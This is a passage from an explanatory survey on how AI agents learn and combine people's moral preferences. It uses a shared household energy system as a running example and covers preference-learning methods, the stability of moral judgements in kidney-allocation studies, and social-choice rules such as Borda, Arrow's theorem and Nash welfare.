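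Choosing questions by volume removal helped. The agents' behaviour got closer to the target as the number of chosen questions increased, whereas 50 random questions gave a worse match than 25. The match became much worse when the program gave a random answer 10% of the time. Even when it did so 30% of the time, chosen questions did slightly better than random questions that were all answered correctly.

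In another run, the program always preferred the trajectory with more broken vases, yet the agent learned to break fewer. Both demonstrators had avoided vases, and no positive weighting of their rewards could favour breaking them. This restriction protects the agent from a malicious user, provided that every demonstrator behaves safely. But it also prevents the agent from learning, through comparisons, a value missing from all its rewards, such as a quiet night.

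The researchers also compared MORAL with an older method that learns a single reward model from comparisons alone. In a smaller simulation, the agent had to rescue six people and spend its remaining time fighting a fire. After 25 comparisons, MORAL's agent rescued 5.8 people on average and spent 40 steps on the fire. With 1,000 comparisons, the older method rescued 5.6 people but spent only 12 steps on the fire. The test was uneven, since only MORAL's agent had demonstrations and a hand-written reward for firefighting. In all these experiments, programs gave the answers, so there were no errors from fatigue or from misunderstanding a trajectory.

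### What later work changed

*Learning the Value Systems of Societies with Preference-based Multi-objective Reinforcement Learning* (2026) warns that learning values from demonstrations may produce rewards that separate the best behaviour from the rest but don't rank the rest correctly. This is a serious flaw for an agent that handles dilemmas, where every option falls short and the agent needs to know which is least bad.

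In *LEMUR* (Adikari, Peng and colleagues, 2026), several teachers compare trajectories instead of giving demonstrations, and the agent learns a separate reward model for each teacher. It then trains a set of policies that weight the teachers differently, and each person can select the policy they like best. On four simulated control tasks, this came closer than the alternatives to matching an agent that knew the true rewards. This method suits people who each have their own robot, but Anna and Ben share one heating system and would still have to agree on a policy.

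Some newer methods also use questions that are harder to answer. In *Preference-based Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* (2025), the teacher judges which of two trajectories is better under a given list of weights. LEMUR varies the weights slightly from one question to the next, because answers under a single set of weights would reveal only one combination of the underlying rewards. A program can easily calculate which week is better if equity has a weight of 0.45, but Anna would probably find this as hard as setting the weights herself. Adikari and colleagues report that LEMUR also learned effective compromises with an ordinary reward model that did not need such questions.

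The household agent may not need to learn rewards, since its judging agents already supply one for each value. *On Generalizing Preference-based Reinforcement Learning to Multi-Objective Problems* (2026) treats this as a separate problem, in which the objectives are known and the agent only has to learn the user's weights from comparisons.

### How far does an answer reach?

Anna can read a stored rule, see that it applies on winter evenings when the battery is low, and delete it if she disagrees. If a situation falls outside any of the rule's eleven ranges, the agent asks her. Narrow ranges therefore cover very few situations. Even if a new situation has a 90% chance of falling within each range, independently of the others, it has only a 31% chance of falling within all eleven. With wide ranges, the agent asks fewer questions but applies her answer to evenings she never considered.

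Learned weights apply to every situation for which the agent can estimate rewards, including evenings unlike any that Anna has compared. Suppose she has only compared ordinary weeks, in which the neighbours always had a reasonable supply, and the agent has learned weights of 0.6 for well-being and 0.4 for equity. During a severe shortage, it can take a large share, with a well-being ratio of 0.9 and an equity ratio of 0.1, or a smaller share, with ratios of 0.4 and 0.6. The large share scores 0.58 and the smaller one 0.48, so the agent takes the large share with no sign that something is wrong. Anna might never accept an equity ratio of 0.1, but her answers could not have shown this. With stored rules, the agent would have asked her, because the neighbourhood's supply would have been below her lower bound.

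The thesis chapter suggests storing a formula instead of an action, such as "choose the action that maximises well-being". Anna could still read it, and it would keep working if the agent later learned new actions. The agent might derive such formulas from her choices. It could also combine the two methods, using learned weights to decide which options to show first and acting without asking only inside a context that Anna has approved.

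### When adaptive questions backfire

Keswani and colleagues argue that active learning, which chooses each question based on earlier answers, depends on three assumptions that may fail for moral preferences: the person's preferences stay the same during questioning, the model can represent how the person decides, and the answers contain little noise. They tested each assumption on simulated people who compared pairs of cases, such as two patients needing the same kidney. Each case had 3 to 15 features, and the learner asked up to 50 questions. They compared random questions with two kinds of active learning. A Bayesian method asked about the pair that would provide the most information, and the other method asked about the pair closest to the learner's current boundary between the two answers.

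To test stability, they changed the person's weights partway through. Before the change, both active methods were more accurate than random questions. With five features, the Bayesian method often recovered quickly and overtook random questions again. With ten features and a change after 20 or 30 questions, both active methods were often no better than random questions, and sometimes worse. An active learner chooses questions to refine what it has already learned, so outdated answers lead it to ask about the wrong things.

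Active learning, which chooses questions adaptively, also helped less as the learner's model became less accurate, and it lost most of its advantage when the model was badly wrong. The learner assumed that people add up weighted features, but some of the simulated people followed if-then rules, considered combinations of features or used information that the learner lacked. When the simulated people followed if-then rules and there were few features, random questions worked as well or better.

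The effect of noise depended on its source. When people had fixed weights but sometimes erred on close cases, the Bayesian method remained more accurate than random questions even with a lot of noise. When their weights varied from one question to the next, neither active method had much advantage. *MORAL* does not show whether active methods help when weights vary, because its noise test replaced some answers with random ones and kept the person's target ratio fixed.

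Keswani and colleagues suggest ignoring the first few answers or giving recent ones more weight, and using models that allow features to interact. But a designer has to know which problem to expect, and the results come entirely from simulated people. A household agent could hedge by asking some questions at random. If its predictions are much worse on the random questions than on the ones it chose, its model of the user is probably wrong.

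### Changing an answer

Anna may regret an answer, perhaps after talking to the neighbours. Correcting it in QSOM-MORL is technically simple because the agent only has to replace the stored action or move the bounds, though the prototype has no screen for this. Each correction affects only one context, so if Anna now cares more about equity in general, she has to find and edit every context that reflects her old view.

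With learned weights, a few new answers can change the agent's behaviour everywhere, but the old answers still count. Suppose Anna compares the two weeks from the earlier table ten times in autumn and always picks the fairer one. In winter she changes her mind and picks the warmer one ten times. Under the Bradley-Terry formula, the agent is then more than 99% sure that she weights the two values equally, which was never her view. Giving recent answers more weight would fix this, but the agent would also forget old answers that she still agrees with.

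Users may also want to edit the proposed actions directly instead of picking one from the list, as respondents to Chaput's questionnaire did. This is reasonable, but it can disrupt the agent's plan, because each Q-value is calculated on the assumption that the agent will follow the rest of that plan.

Suppose the agent plans to save the battery at six o'clock, for a well-being reward of 0.5, and use it at nine, for a reward of 0.9. With a discount factor of 0.9 and no rewards after nine, the plan is worth 0.5 + 0.9 × 0.9 = 1.31. Anna changes the first action to use the battery at six instead. This raises the reward at six to 0.8, but the battery is empty at nine and the reward then is only 0.2, so the total falls to 0.98. Anna could not have seen this drop on the screen, because the agent has no Q-value for an action it has never tried.

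Picking from the list can cause a milder version of the same problem. During practice, the agent estimates each exploration profile's Q-values assuming that the same profile will also guide its later actions. If Anna picks an option from the well-being profile at six and one from the equity profile at seven, the forecasts she saw for the first option may no longer hold.

The agent could reduce the problem by simulating the rest of the evening after each edit and showing the user the result before it acts, but Chaput lists planning around such changes as an open question. Comparing whole trajectories avoids the difficulty, because the user judges the entire sequence and the agent then relearns its behaviour. However, the agents in Delivery trained for eight million simulated steps, so this method is too slow for someone who wants a warmer living room tonight.

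## Are people's moral preferences stable enough to learn from?

When Anna settles a dilemma, the agent stores her answer on the assumption that she would give the same one next week. Researchers have tested this assumption by asking people the same moral question several times. In their studies, participants decide which of two patients should get the only available kidney.

Boerstler, Keswani and colleagues (2024), in *On The Stability of Moral Preferences*, ran two small online studies with up to ten sessions over two weeks. Each session had 60 questions, six of which appeared in every session with the patients and their features in a different order. They analysed everyone who gave at least 300 answers, 19 people in the first study and 52 in the second.

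*Response stability* is the share of a person's answers to a repeated question that match that person's more common answer. On easy questions, where almost everyone chose the same patient, stability was at least 99%. On the three hard questions in the second study, it was between 86% and 88%, and only five of the 52 participants answered every repeated question the same way each time.

In *Moral Change or Noise?*, Keswani, Cousins and colleagues (2025) repeated the exercise with 404 people who completed three to five sessions, usually about two days apart. On average, participants departed from their usual answer 6% to 20% of the time, depending on the question. They were most consistent when seven of the eight features favoured the same patient.

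If Anna's stability on a question is 86%, an agent that asks her once has a 14% chance of storing the answer she usually rejects. Two of her answers, given on different days, would disagree 24% of the time (2 × 0.86 × 0.14). The household agent should expect stability near the low end of the range, because it asks only when values conflict. An agent that chooses its questions adaptively has the same problem, because it tends to pick close calls.

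### What happens to a model trained on the answers?

Boerstler and colleagues trained a separate model on each session and compared the models' predictions for every possible pair of patients. In the second study, two models of the same person agreed on 80% of pairs on average, only slightly more than the 73% for models of two different people.

That comparison exaggerates how much people change, because 60 answers are too few to train an accurate model. When the researchers replaced the answers with those of a fixed rule, models from different sessions still agreed on only 89% of pairs. More than half of the disagreement might therefore have appeared even if people had been perfectly consistent. The models predicted participants' choices with about 90% accuracy in both studies, but the researchers did not test whether accuracy fell over time.

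In the larger study, Keswani and colleagues grouped participants by how stable their answers were and by how well the models from successive sessions agreed. Models trained on each person's own answers had an error rate 16 percentage points higher for the 153 people who were unstable on both measures than for the 147 who were stable on both. The gap was 5 points for a single language model trained on everyone's answers, but that model was less accurate for all groups.

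Some of this error is unavoidable. If Anna gives her less common answer to a question 20% of the time, no model that sees only the question can predict her answer with more than 80% accuracy. A rising error rate is more worrying because it suggests that the model is going out of date. When the researchers trained a model on one session and tested it on later ones, the error rate for the doubly unstable group rose significantly with the number of questions since training in three of four cases. The rise was smaller for everyone else. Participants who completed all five sessions took only about eight days, so the study can't show how quickly a model becomes outdated over a year.

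### Why does an answer change?

Anna may have tapped the screen without reading, may find the two options almost equally good, or may have changed her mind. The agent should respond differently in each case.

Carelessness explains little of the instability in the 2024 studies. In the second study, participants had to confirm each choice, and they went back to change it less than 2% of the time. Leaving out quick answers did not make the rest more stable. On the hard questions, people took longer when they gave the answer they chose less often, 11 to 14 seconds on average instead of 9 to 10. But the researchers had already discarded every session in which someone failed an attention check, and Anna might well be that inattentive while cooking dinner. If she gives a quick answer that contradicts several earlier ones, the agent should ask her to confirm it before overwriting anything.

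There is better evidence that people's answers are less stable on close calls. Boerstler and colleagues estimated how much weight each person gave each feature, and used the weights to score both patients. Answers were less stable when the scores were closer (on the hard questions, the gap and stability had a correlation of 0.54). This test is partly circular, because the estimates included the repeated questions, so wavering on a question would make its scores look close. Keswani and colleagues estimated the weights from the other questions only, and still found less stability on close calls.

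If the options are nearly equal for Anna, asking her repeatedly is pointless, and the agent can treat both as acceptable to her. However, Boerstler and colleagues point out that the kidney patients care about the outcome even when the person choosing between them is indifferent. Anna's neighbours also care about the outcome, so when she has no clear preference, the agent could choose the option they prefer.

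When Anna really changes her mind, the agent should replace her old answer and check other answers that rest on the same view. To recognise a change of mind, the agent needs to record when she gave each answer, because response stability ignores order. Five answers of "large share" followed by five of "buy from the grid" give a stability of 50%, the same as if she had alternated. If she were answering at random and gave each answer five times, the probability of a single switch like this, in either direction, would be only 2 in 252, or 0.8%.

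Even a lasting change can be hard to interpret. In the larger study, people with stable answers tended to rely on fewer features as the sessions went on. Keswani and colleagues suggest that these people may have grown tired, which would make their earlier answers better, or may have worked out what mattered to them, which would make their later answers better. The choices alone do not show which explanation is right, so the agent would have to ask people for their reasons.

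### What do people's reasons add?

In *Can AI Model the Complexities of Human Moral Decision-Making?*, Keswani, Conitzer and colleagues (2025) interviewed 20 members of the American public about the same kind of kidney decision. Each participant compared three pairs of patients and explained the choices aloud. Many models of moral preferences assume that people add up weighted features, so each extra year on the waiting list adds the same amount to a patient's score, whatever the patient's other features. The interviews cast doubt on this assumption in several ways.

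Half of the participants applied cut-offs or otherwise transformed a feature before using it. One considered only whether a patient had dependents, not how many, reasoning that losing a parent is terrible whether it happens to one child or two. Other participants let one feature determine the importance of another, for example by counting dependents only if they were young. Several ignored small differences. One disregarded a two-year gap in waiting time because the patients differed by more in the years of life they stood to gain.

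Anna might similarly ignore a drop from 21 to 20 degrees next door but care a lot about a drop from 16 to 15. A weighted sum of temperatures gives the two drops the same weight. The household agent's ethical thresholds can represent a minimum acceptable temperature, and its alternative lists of thresholds can represent some interactions between values, but neither represents her reasons for caring.

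Participants' reasons for their choices matter in new situations. Some favoured patients who had waited longer because those patients probably needed the kidney urgently, others because the patients had suffered longer on dialysis, and others because they thought queues should be fair. These people would make the same choice in many cases but might disagree about a patient who has waited for years and is still fairly healthy.

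Four of the 20 participants changed an opinion during the interview, and six were unsure of their judgements. One first said that working hours should not matter, then began to use them as a sign of quality of life after the transplant. Many said that assigning weights best described how they decided, but they could rank the weights only roughly. The sample is small, and people may invent reasons after choosing, but the interviews cast doubt on whether a simple weighted sum describes how everyone decides.

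### Several values in one person

Flanigan and Si (2026) argue in *Internal Pluralism and the Limits of Pairwise Comparisons* that forced choices can mislead an agent even when a person's values are perfectly stable. They use *internal pluralism* to mean that one person judges a system by several priorities, each with its own authority, and may have no settled way to trade them off.

Some priorities can only be judged across several decisions. To adapt one of their examples, suppose the neighbourhood has one spare unit of energy on Tuesday and another on Wednesday. Each can go to Anna's house or to the family next door. Anna gives equality a weight of 0.9 and her own comfort a weight of 0.1.

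| Who gets the spare energy | Equality | Own comfort | Weighted total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anna on both evenings | 0 | 1 | 0.1 |
| One evening each | 1 | 0.5 | 0.95 |
| The neighbours on both evenings | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The agent asks who should get Tuesday's energy. Equality favours Anna if the neighbours will get Wednesday's, and the neighbours if she will. Flanigan and Si write the gain for priority j from choosing option y over y′ as

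Δⱼ = uⱼ(F with y) − uⱼ(F with y′)

where F is what the system does in all other situations and uⱼ measures how well the overall result serves the priority. For equality, Δ is +1 or −1 depending on Wednesday, and the two possibilities cancel out. Anna's mild preference for her own comfort therefore decides her answer, and the same happens when the agent asks about Wednesday. The agent concludes that she wants the energy on both evenings, which gives her a total of 0.1 when she could have had 0.95.

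They prove that if a priority cancels out like this in every question, no number of such questions can reveal its weight. The proof assumes that people give equal consideration to everything the system might do elsewhere. In practice, Anna may remember who got the energy yesterday. The agent could help by showing her the recent history or by asking her to compare whole weeks.

Forced choices also hide whether a person is conflicted or indifferent. In Flanigan and Si's model, s⁺ is the total weighted evidence for one option and s⁻ is the total for the other. A person is indifferent if s⁺ + s⁻ is below a threshold. She is conflicted if the sum is large enough but the difference between s⁺ and s⁻ is too small a fraction of the sum.

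Suppose the threshold and the required fraction are both 0.25. When Anna compares the large share with buying from the grid, s⁺ is 0.40 and s⁻ is 0.36. The difference of 0.04 is far below a quarter of their sum, 0.76, so she is conflicted. When she compares running the dishwasher at two and at three in the morning, s⁺ is 0.05 and s⁻ is 0.01, which are too small to reach the threshold, so she is indifferent. A Bradley-Terry model uses only the difference, which is 0.04 in both cases, so it treats them alike, even though the agent should consult her about the energy but not about the dishwasher.

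### When people cannot choose

*Indecision Modeling* (McElfresh, Chan and colleagues, 2020) tested what happens when people can decline to choose. In a pilot study, participants answered 15 questions about which patient should get a kidney. Sixty participants had to pick a patient. The other 62 could also answer "flip a coin", and did so in 275 of their 930 answers (30%).

A designer might discard the coin-flip answers, or count each as half a vote for each patient. Discarding them gave the less popular patient 11% of the votes, and splitting them gave 23%. In the group that had to decide, that patient got 17%. If the two groups were otherwise alike, these figures imply that about 70% of the answers that would have been coin flips went to the more popular patient. People who say they cannot choose may therefore still lean one way.

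McElfresh and colleagues collect several explanations for indecision from psychology, philosophy and economics. The table applies four of them to Anna and gives a possible response to each.

| Why she cannot choose | What the agent could do |
|---|---|
| The options seem equally good to her | Pick either, or the one that is better for the neighbours |
| Neither option is good enough | Look for another option, or tell her that none exists |
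| Each option is better on a different value | Show her the trade-off and use an agreed default until she decides |
| She does not want to be responsible for the result | Follow a procedure that everyone affected has accepted |

"I cannot choose" is thus too vague to act on by itself, but it can still help the agent learn. Suppose one option is better for well-being and the other is better for equity by the same amount. If Anna must choose and picks the warmer house, the agent learns only that her weight on well-being is probably above 0.5. If she says she is torn, then under the model above, with a required fraction of 0.25, that weight is between 0.375 and 0.625.

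Flanigan and Si measured this advantage with simulated people who had five priorities. In the first test, undecided people had to answer by flipping a coin, following their most important decisive priority or favouring whoever resembled them. The learned system lost 0.5% to 2.6% of the available utility on average, but 17% to 39% in the worst cases. In a second test, people could report being undecided. With moderate indecision, the error in the learned weights after 100 questions was 0.014, on a scale from 0 to 2. The error was 0.16 when people had to choose, even though they chose exactly as the learner assumed, and 0.34 when the learner discarded the undecided answers.

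Distinguishing conflict from indifference barely changed the speed of learning, so one "undecided" button may be enough for that purpose. But the simulated people reported their indecision accurately, apart from some random noise. Flanigan and Si acknowledge that real people might press the button to avoid the effort of deciding, and that the benefit may be smaller when the learner does not choose its questions adaptively.

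An "undecided" button is still worth adding, because without it the agent would store a confident answer that Anna never gave. But if she presses it on 30% of dilemmas, the agent's default will determine much of how the house runs.

### Asking again, talking it over and expiry dates

The simplest way to deal with an unreliable answer is to ask again. If Anna gives her usual answer 86% of the time, and her lapses are independent, the majority of three answers matches it 95% of the time. If she gives it only 60% of the time, the majority matches it only 65% of the time. Repetition therefore corrects occasional lapses well but helps little when a person is nearly undecided. It also triples the number of questions, so the agent should reserve it for choices with serious consequences. Boerstler and colleagues accept one round of questions when preferences are clear, but recommend repeating difficult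 questions when the stakes are high.

Discussion before answering could reveal cut-offs and reasons that people's choices alone don't show. In the kidney interviews, Keswani and colleagues saw people revise their views as they explained them, and they suggest that discussion could be desirable if the resulting answers better represent people's final preferences. They did not compare answers with and without discussion, so the interviews do not show that it makes answers more stable. An interviewer's questions might also push people towards a view. The agent could offer Anna a conversation when she first sets up her thresholds, and on ordinary evenings just give her the option of adding a sentence of explanation.

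An expiry date would make the agent check a stored answer after a set time. The right interval depends on how often people really change their minds. Let k be the cost of asking, c the chance per month that Anna's view changes, and L the monthly loss from following an outdated answer. If the agent checks every T months and c is small, the average monthly cost is about

k/T + cLT/2

because a change goes unnoticed for half the interval on average. The cost is lowest when T = √(2k/(cL)). With k = 1, c = 0.02 and L = 25, the agent should check every two months. If Anna's views change a quarter as often, it should check every four.

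The stability studies don't give a value for c over months, and Keswani and colleagues found large differences between people even over a few days. If all users' answers expired after the same interval, the agent would therefore ask some people again too often and others too late. The agent could start with a long interval and occasionally recheck a few randomly chosen stored answers. If Anna contradicts one, the agent should ask whether she has changed her mind or found the choice difficult, and shorten the interval only if she has changed her mind.

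## By what rules can conflicting preferences be combined?

An agent that knows exactly what each household wants must still divide one energy supply among households that disagree. An aggregation rule turns their preferences into one decision, but sensible rules can produce different decisions from the same preferences.

Suppose nine households face a power shortage and have three options. Under A, the neighbourhood buys power from the national grid and splits the bill equally. Under B, every home accepts the same cut. Under C, the coldest homes get power first. Each household ranks the options and scores them from 0 to 10, and the numbers are invented.

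| Households | Ranking | Score for A | Score for B | Score for C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Four | A, B, C | 6 | 5 | 4 |
| Three | C, B, A | 0 | 3 | 10 |
| Two | B, C, A | 0 | 10 | 9 |

Under *plurality*, each household votes for its favourite response, and the one with the most votes wins. A wins with four votes, even though the other five households rank it last.

*Pairwise majority* compares the responses two at a time. Five households prefer B to A, and six prefer B to C, so B wins. An option that beats every other option in this way is a *Condorcet winner*. Some groups have no Condorcet winner, so *Copeland's rule* picks the option that wins the most pairwise contests.

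The *Borda count* gives each option points based on its place in each ranking. With three options, first place earns two points, second place one, and last place none. B gets 11 points, and A and C get 8 each.

The other two rules use the scores. The *average score* rule, which economists call utilitarian, picks C. The *worst-off* rule, also called egalitarian, picks the response whose lowest score is highest, which is C again.

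| Rule | A | B | C | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plurality (first choices) | 4 | 2 | 3 | A |
| Pairwise majority (contests won) | 0 | 2 | 1 | B |
| Borda count (points) | 8 | 11 | 8 | B |
| Average score | 2.7 | 5.4 | 7.1 | C |
| Worst-off (lowest score) | 0 | 3 | 4 | C |

Whoever picks the rule therefore decides how the neighbourhood handles the shortage. *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (Halpern, Micha and colleagues, 2026), a survey of recent work on combining human judgements, describes the Borda count as favouring options that many people find acceptable over options with intense but narrower support. Critics object that this can favour bland options over distinctive ones.

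### Can the agent compare one person's scores with another's?

C has the highest average because three households give it 10, while the four that like it least give it 4. Those four use only scores from 4 to 6. They may care little about the outcome, or they may avoid extreme numbers.

If the four households avoid extreme numbers, the agent could stretch every household's scores to run from 0 to 10. The four households' scores become 10, 5 and 0, and the other households' scores stay the same. B then has the highest average, 5.4 against 5.3 for C and 4.4 for A. B also wins under the worst-off rule, because its lowest score is 3, while A and C each have a lowest score of 0. Plurality, pairwise majority and the Borda count give the same results as before, since no household's ranking has changed.

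Watching what people do would not show which scale is right. *Policy Aggregation* (Alamdari, Ebadian and Procaccia, 2024) points out that a person's best course of action stays the same if we double all their rewards or add a constant to them. An agent that infers rewards from behaviour therefore cannot tell whether one household cares twice as much as another.

There is still a well-known argument for adding up scores, based on a theorem that the economist John Harsanyi published in 1955. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024) examines this argument critically. Suppose that each person and the agent compare uncertain outcomes by their expected utility, and that the agent prefers one outcome to another whenever everyone does. The agent's utility must then be a weighted sum of the individuals' utilities. But the theorem doesn't determine the weights. Giving each of the four households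 a weight of 5 has the same effect as multiplying their scores by 5, so the theorem supports choosing C under one set of weights and B under another.

Putting everyone on a common scale also involves a choice. *Preference Elicitation for Policy Optimization and Application to Aligning Heart Transplantation* (2026) averages people's weights on different considerations after dividing each person's list of weights by its length, the square root of the sum of the squared weights. Its appendix mentions scaling each list to add up to 1 instead. Suppose one person cares only about the first of two considerations, and another cares about both equally. In the average, the second consideration counts 41% as much as the first when each list is divided by its length, but 33% as much when each list adds up to 1.

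A designer can avoid part of the problem by multiplying scores instead of adding them, which is called *Nash welfare*. Doubling one household's scores doubles the product for every option, so the winner stays the same, though adding a constant to the scores can still change the winner. Multiplying also favours equality. In an example from Halpern and colleagues, one option gives everyone a utility of 2, and another gives half the people 3 and the other half 1. The averages are equal, but for two people the products are 4 and 3. *Generating Fair Consensus Statements with Social Choice on Token-Level MDPs* (2025) uses this rule to choose a lottery over statements for a group. It maximises the sum of the logarithms of people's expected utilities, which is equivalent to maximising the product of those utilities.

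### What Arrow's theorem rules out

A designer who distrusts scores might look for an ideal rule that uses only rankings. The economist Kenneth Arrow proved in 1951 that some natural requirements for such a rule are incompatible. The standard form of his theorem assumes at least three options and a finite group of at least two people, who may rank the options in any order, with ties allowed. The rule must turn every possible set of rankings into a collective ranking of all the options. This ranking must be transitive: if x is at least as good as y, and y is at least as good as z, then x is at least as good as z. No such rule meets all of these conditions:

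- *Unanimity:* if everyone ranks x above y, so does the collective ranking.
- *Independence of irrelevant alternatives:* the collective ranking of x and y depends only on how each person ranks x against y.
- *Non-dictatorship:* there is no one person whose strict preference between any two options always becomes the collective preference.

Plurality violates independence. Among the nine households, A has more first choices than B. If a broken cable makes C impossible, C's three supporters switch to B, and B beats A by five votes to four, even though no household has changed its preference between A and B.

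The Borda count violates it too. Suppose the agent adds A′, which buys slightly more power than A, and every household ranks it just below A. A first place now earns three points. A gets 17 points and B gets 16, so adding A′ has made A the winner. Removing near-duplicates before showing people the options, as QSOM-MORL does, would therefore also make a Borda count fairer.

Pairwise majority meets all three conditions but may not produce a transitive ranking. Suppose three households rank the responses A, B, C; B, C, A; and C, A, B. Two of the three prefer A to B, two prefer B to C, and two prefer C to A, so the majority's preferences form a cycle even though each household's ranking is consistent.

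An agent that only has to choose one action can still need a collective ranking, because its options change from one evening to the next. Suppose it breaks the circle by choosing A. If B is unavailable the following evening, the agent will switch to C, which a majority prefers to A, only because an option it had already rejected has disappeared.

With only two options, majority voting meets all the conditions in Arrow's theorem, so the theorem does not show that every rule is equally bad or that every group is deadlocked. Majority voting also works with more options when people's preferences have a suitable structure. Suppose Anna wants 21 degrees, Ben wants 17 and their lodger wants 18, and each of them likes a temperature less the further it is from their ideal. The middle choice, 18, beats any lower temperature with the votes of Anna and the lodger, and any higher one with the votes of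 Ben and the lodger. Preferences like these cannot produce a circle, and many household settings are of this kind. The choice between A, B and C is harder because the responses do not lie along a single scale.

Arrow's theorem also assumes that the rule uses no information about how strongly people feel. If the nine households' scores are comparable, averaging them gives a consistent ranking in which the order of A and B depends only on the scores for A and B. The designer then has to justify comparing the households' scores instead of giving up one of Arrow's conditions.

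### Learning how people would vote

Asking millions of people to vote takes too long when a car's brakes have failed. *A Voting-Based System for Ethical Decision Making* (Noothigattu, Gaikwad and colleagues, 2017) proposes predicting the votes instead. Its four-step system would act only when there is no technical way to avoid the dilemma and the law does not settle it.

First, people compare pairs of outcomes. Each outcome is a list of features, such as how many children would die.

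The system then learns a model of each voter. It gives voter i a list of weights βᵢ, one for each feature, and assumes that the voter prefers outcome x to outcome z with probability

P(x ≻ z) = Φ(βᵢ · (x − z))

Here Φ converts a difference in utility into a probability. A difference of 0 gives 50%, and 1 gives 84%. The learned weights are those that make the voter's actual answers most likely.

In the third step, the system summarises all N voters by averaging their weights:

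β̄ = (1/N) Σᵢ βᵢ

Finally, when the car faces a new dilemma, it chooses the available outcome with the highest value of β̄ · x. This takes almost no time because the system has done the averaging in advance.

Noothigattu and colleagues prove that the choice of voting rule no longer matters at this last step. Their theorem covers every rule that treats all voters alike and all options alike, and never harms an option when voters move it up their rankings. These rules include plurality, the Borda count and Copeland's rule. If the votes come from the summary model, the outcome with the highest average utility wins or ties for first place under every such rule. The choice is also stable under the Borda count or Copeland's rule, meaning that removing losing options never changes the winner.

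This guarantee applies to the summary model, which treats disagreement as random variation around one shared set of weights. No model of this type could produce the nine households' rankings, because plurality and the Borda count disagree on them. The system removes the conflict by averaging the voters before it applies any rule, so the designers have in effect chosen a rule at the averaging step.

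Averaging weights also gives more influence to voters who answer consistently, because they get larger weights than those who waver. Suppose two outcomes differ by one unit on a single feature. Five voters have a weight of 1 on it, and four more consistent voters have a weight of −1.3. The average is −0.02, so the system chooses the outcome the four prefer, although the model predicts that the other outcome would get 51% of the votes.

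### The Moral Machine data

Noothigattu and colleagues tested the system with 18,254,285 comparisons by 1,303,778 people on *Moral Machine*, a website about self-driving cars. Each session had 13 dilemmas in which a car with failed brakes must kill one of two groups. The features included whether the victims were passengers or pedestrians, whether pedestrians were crossing legally, and how many there were of each of 20 types of character, from pregnant women to dogs.

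On 3,000 test dilemmas, the summary model picked the same outcome as a Borda count over all the individual models 98.2% of the time with two options and 95.1% of the time with ten. This is good evidence that averaging is an accurate shortcut. The test couldn't check whether the individual models match the people, because nobody knows what the 1.3 million voters would have chosen together.

In simulations with 20 voters, five options and ten features, the learned models produced the correct Borda winner 84.3% of the time after 30 comparisons per voter and 92.4% after 100. With 20 features, accuracy after 30 comparisons was only 74.6%. Moral Machine had 23 features and about 14 comparisons per voter, so many of the individual models were probably poor.

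Noothigattu and colleagues acknowledge that 14 comparisons may be too few, and that visitors to the website may have been poorly informed or answered hastily. They believe that much of this noise cancels out across voters. Averaging should cancel random mistakes, but it can't correct a misunderstanding that most voters share or a bad choice of features. The researchers also question whether a car should consider gender and profession when deciding who dies, and note that the data leave out the probability and degree of harm.

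### Food donations and kidneys

*WeBuildAI* applied the same approach to food donations. When a shop in Pittsburgh donates food, the nonprofit 412 Food Rescue has to decide which of hundreds of organisations should receive it. The voters were a few dozen people with a stake in the result: donors, recipients, volunteers who deliver the food, and the nonprofit's staff. Many answered as many as 100 comparisons, and their models predicted their answers with roughly 90% accuracy. These figures come from Noothigattu and colleagues, some of whom worked on the project. They were writing in 2018, when the WeBuildAI paper was still a manuscript, and they report how well the models predicted answers but give no results for the deliveries. The project's voters knew the problem and answered enough questions, two improvements on Moral Machine that a household agent could copy.

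*Adapting a Kidney Exchange Algorithm to Align with Human Values* (Freedman, Schaich Borg and colleagues, 2020) gives human preferences a narrower role, using them only to break ties. In a kidney exchange, patients with willing but incompatible donors trade donors with one another. An algorithm finds the set of trades that allows the most transplants, but several sets may tie. Because preferences only decide among the tied sets, giving a patient priority could not reduce the number of transplants in a round of matching.

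They first asked 100 people which features the policy should consider. The most popular were age, health-related behaviour and general health. Another 289 people then compared every pair of eight profiles of patients who were young or old, drank rarely or frequently, and were otherwise healthy or had skin cancer in remission. A Bradley-Terry model turned the answers into a score for each profile. The young, healthy patient who rarely drank scored 1, the same patient with cancer in remission scored 0.236, and the old, frequently drinking patient with cancer in remission scored 0.003.

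In 20 simulations of five years each, the ordinary algorithm and the adapted one both matched about 62% of patients. The ordinary one matched all profiles at about the same rate, but the adapted one matched the top profile almost twice as often as the bottom one. Nearly all of the difference was among pairs with hard-to-match blood types. A tie-break can therefore greatly affect some patients' chances of a transplant, even if the total number of transplants stays the same.

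Noothigattu and colleagues criticise these scores as a measure of benefit. If people choose a young patient over an old one 90% of the time, the young patient's score is nine times as high, but saving her is not necessarily nine times as valuable. Freedman and colleagues raise the same doubt. To test whether it matters, they replaced the scores with nearly equal ones, from 1 down to 0.993, that kept the profiles in the same order. The results barely changed. The objection would be more serious if the scores were used to choose between saving one patient and saving two, but they are used only to break ties.

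Freedman and colleagues advised against using their weights in a real exchange. Their volunteers came from an online marketplace and may not represent the public, and a real system would need to use finer categories and involve patients, donors and doctors. The work has mainly led to further research. *Aligning with Heterogeneous Preferences for Kidney Exchange* (2020) used survey data from the Duke University team, and Conitzer, one of Freedman's co-authors, later worked on the kidney interviews that revealed people's cut-offs and doubts. The 2026 heart-transplant research still averages people's weights, but applies them to a whole allocation policy.

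### Combining whole policies

The nine households may face a shortage on many evenings in one winter. If the agent takes a separate majority vote each time, the same five households could win every evening. A *policy*, which specifies what the agent does in every situation, can instead let different households win on different evenings.

The simplest method is to add everyone's rewards together and find the policy with the highest total, but the result depends on how large each person's numbers are. Alamdari and colleagues therefore have people vote on policies. There are too many policies for a direct vote. Even their small test problem, with 243 states and six actions, has about 10¹⁸⁹ policies that always take the same action in the same state.

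Their solution is to describe each policy by how often it takes each action in each state. These descriptions form a geometric shape whose volume the agent can estimate. A person's rating of a policy π is the share of the volume taken up by policies they like no better:

Fᵢ(π) = volume of policies that person i values no more than π / volume of all policies

If a person's rating of a policy is 90%, the policy is among their top 10%. Doubling someone's rewards leaves all their ratings unchanged. The Borda rule chooses the policy with the highest sum of ratings, and *approval voting* chooses the policy that the most people rate above some level, such as 90%. The *max-quantile* rule chooses the policy whose lowest rating is highest.

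In the simplest version of the winter example, a policy only determines how often the agent uses A, B and C. The table gives each group's rating of four such policies, calculated from that group's scores.

| Policy | Four households | Three households | Two households |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always A | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| Always B | 50% | 30% | 100% |
| Always C | 0% | 100% | 90% |
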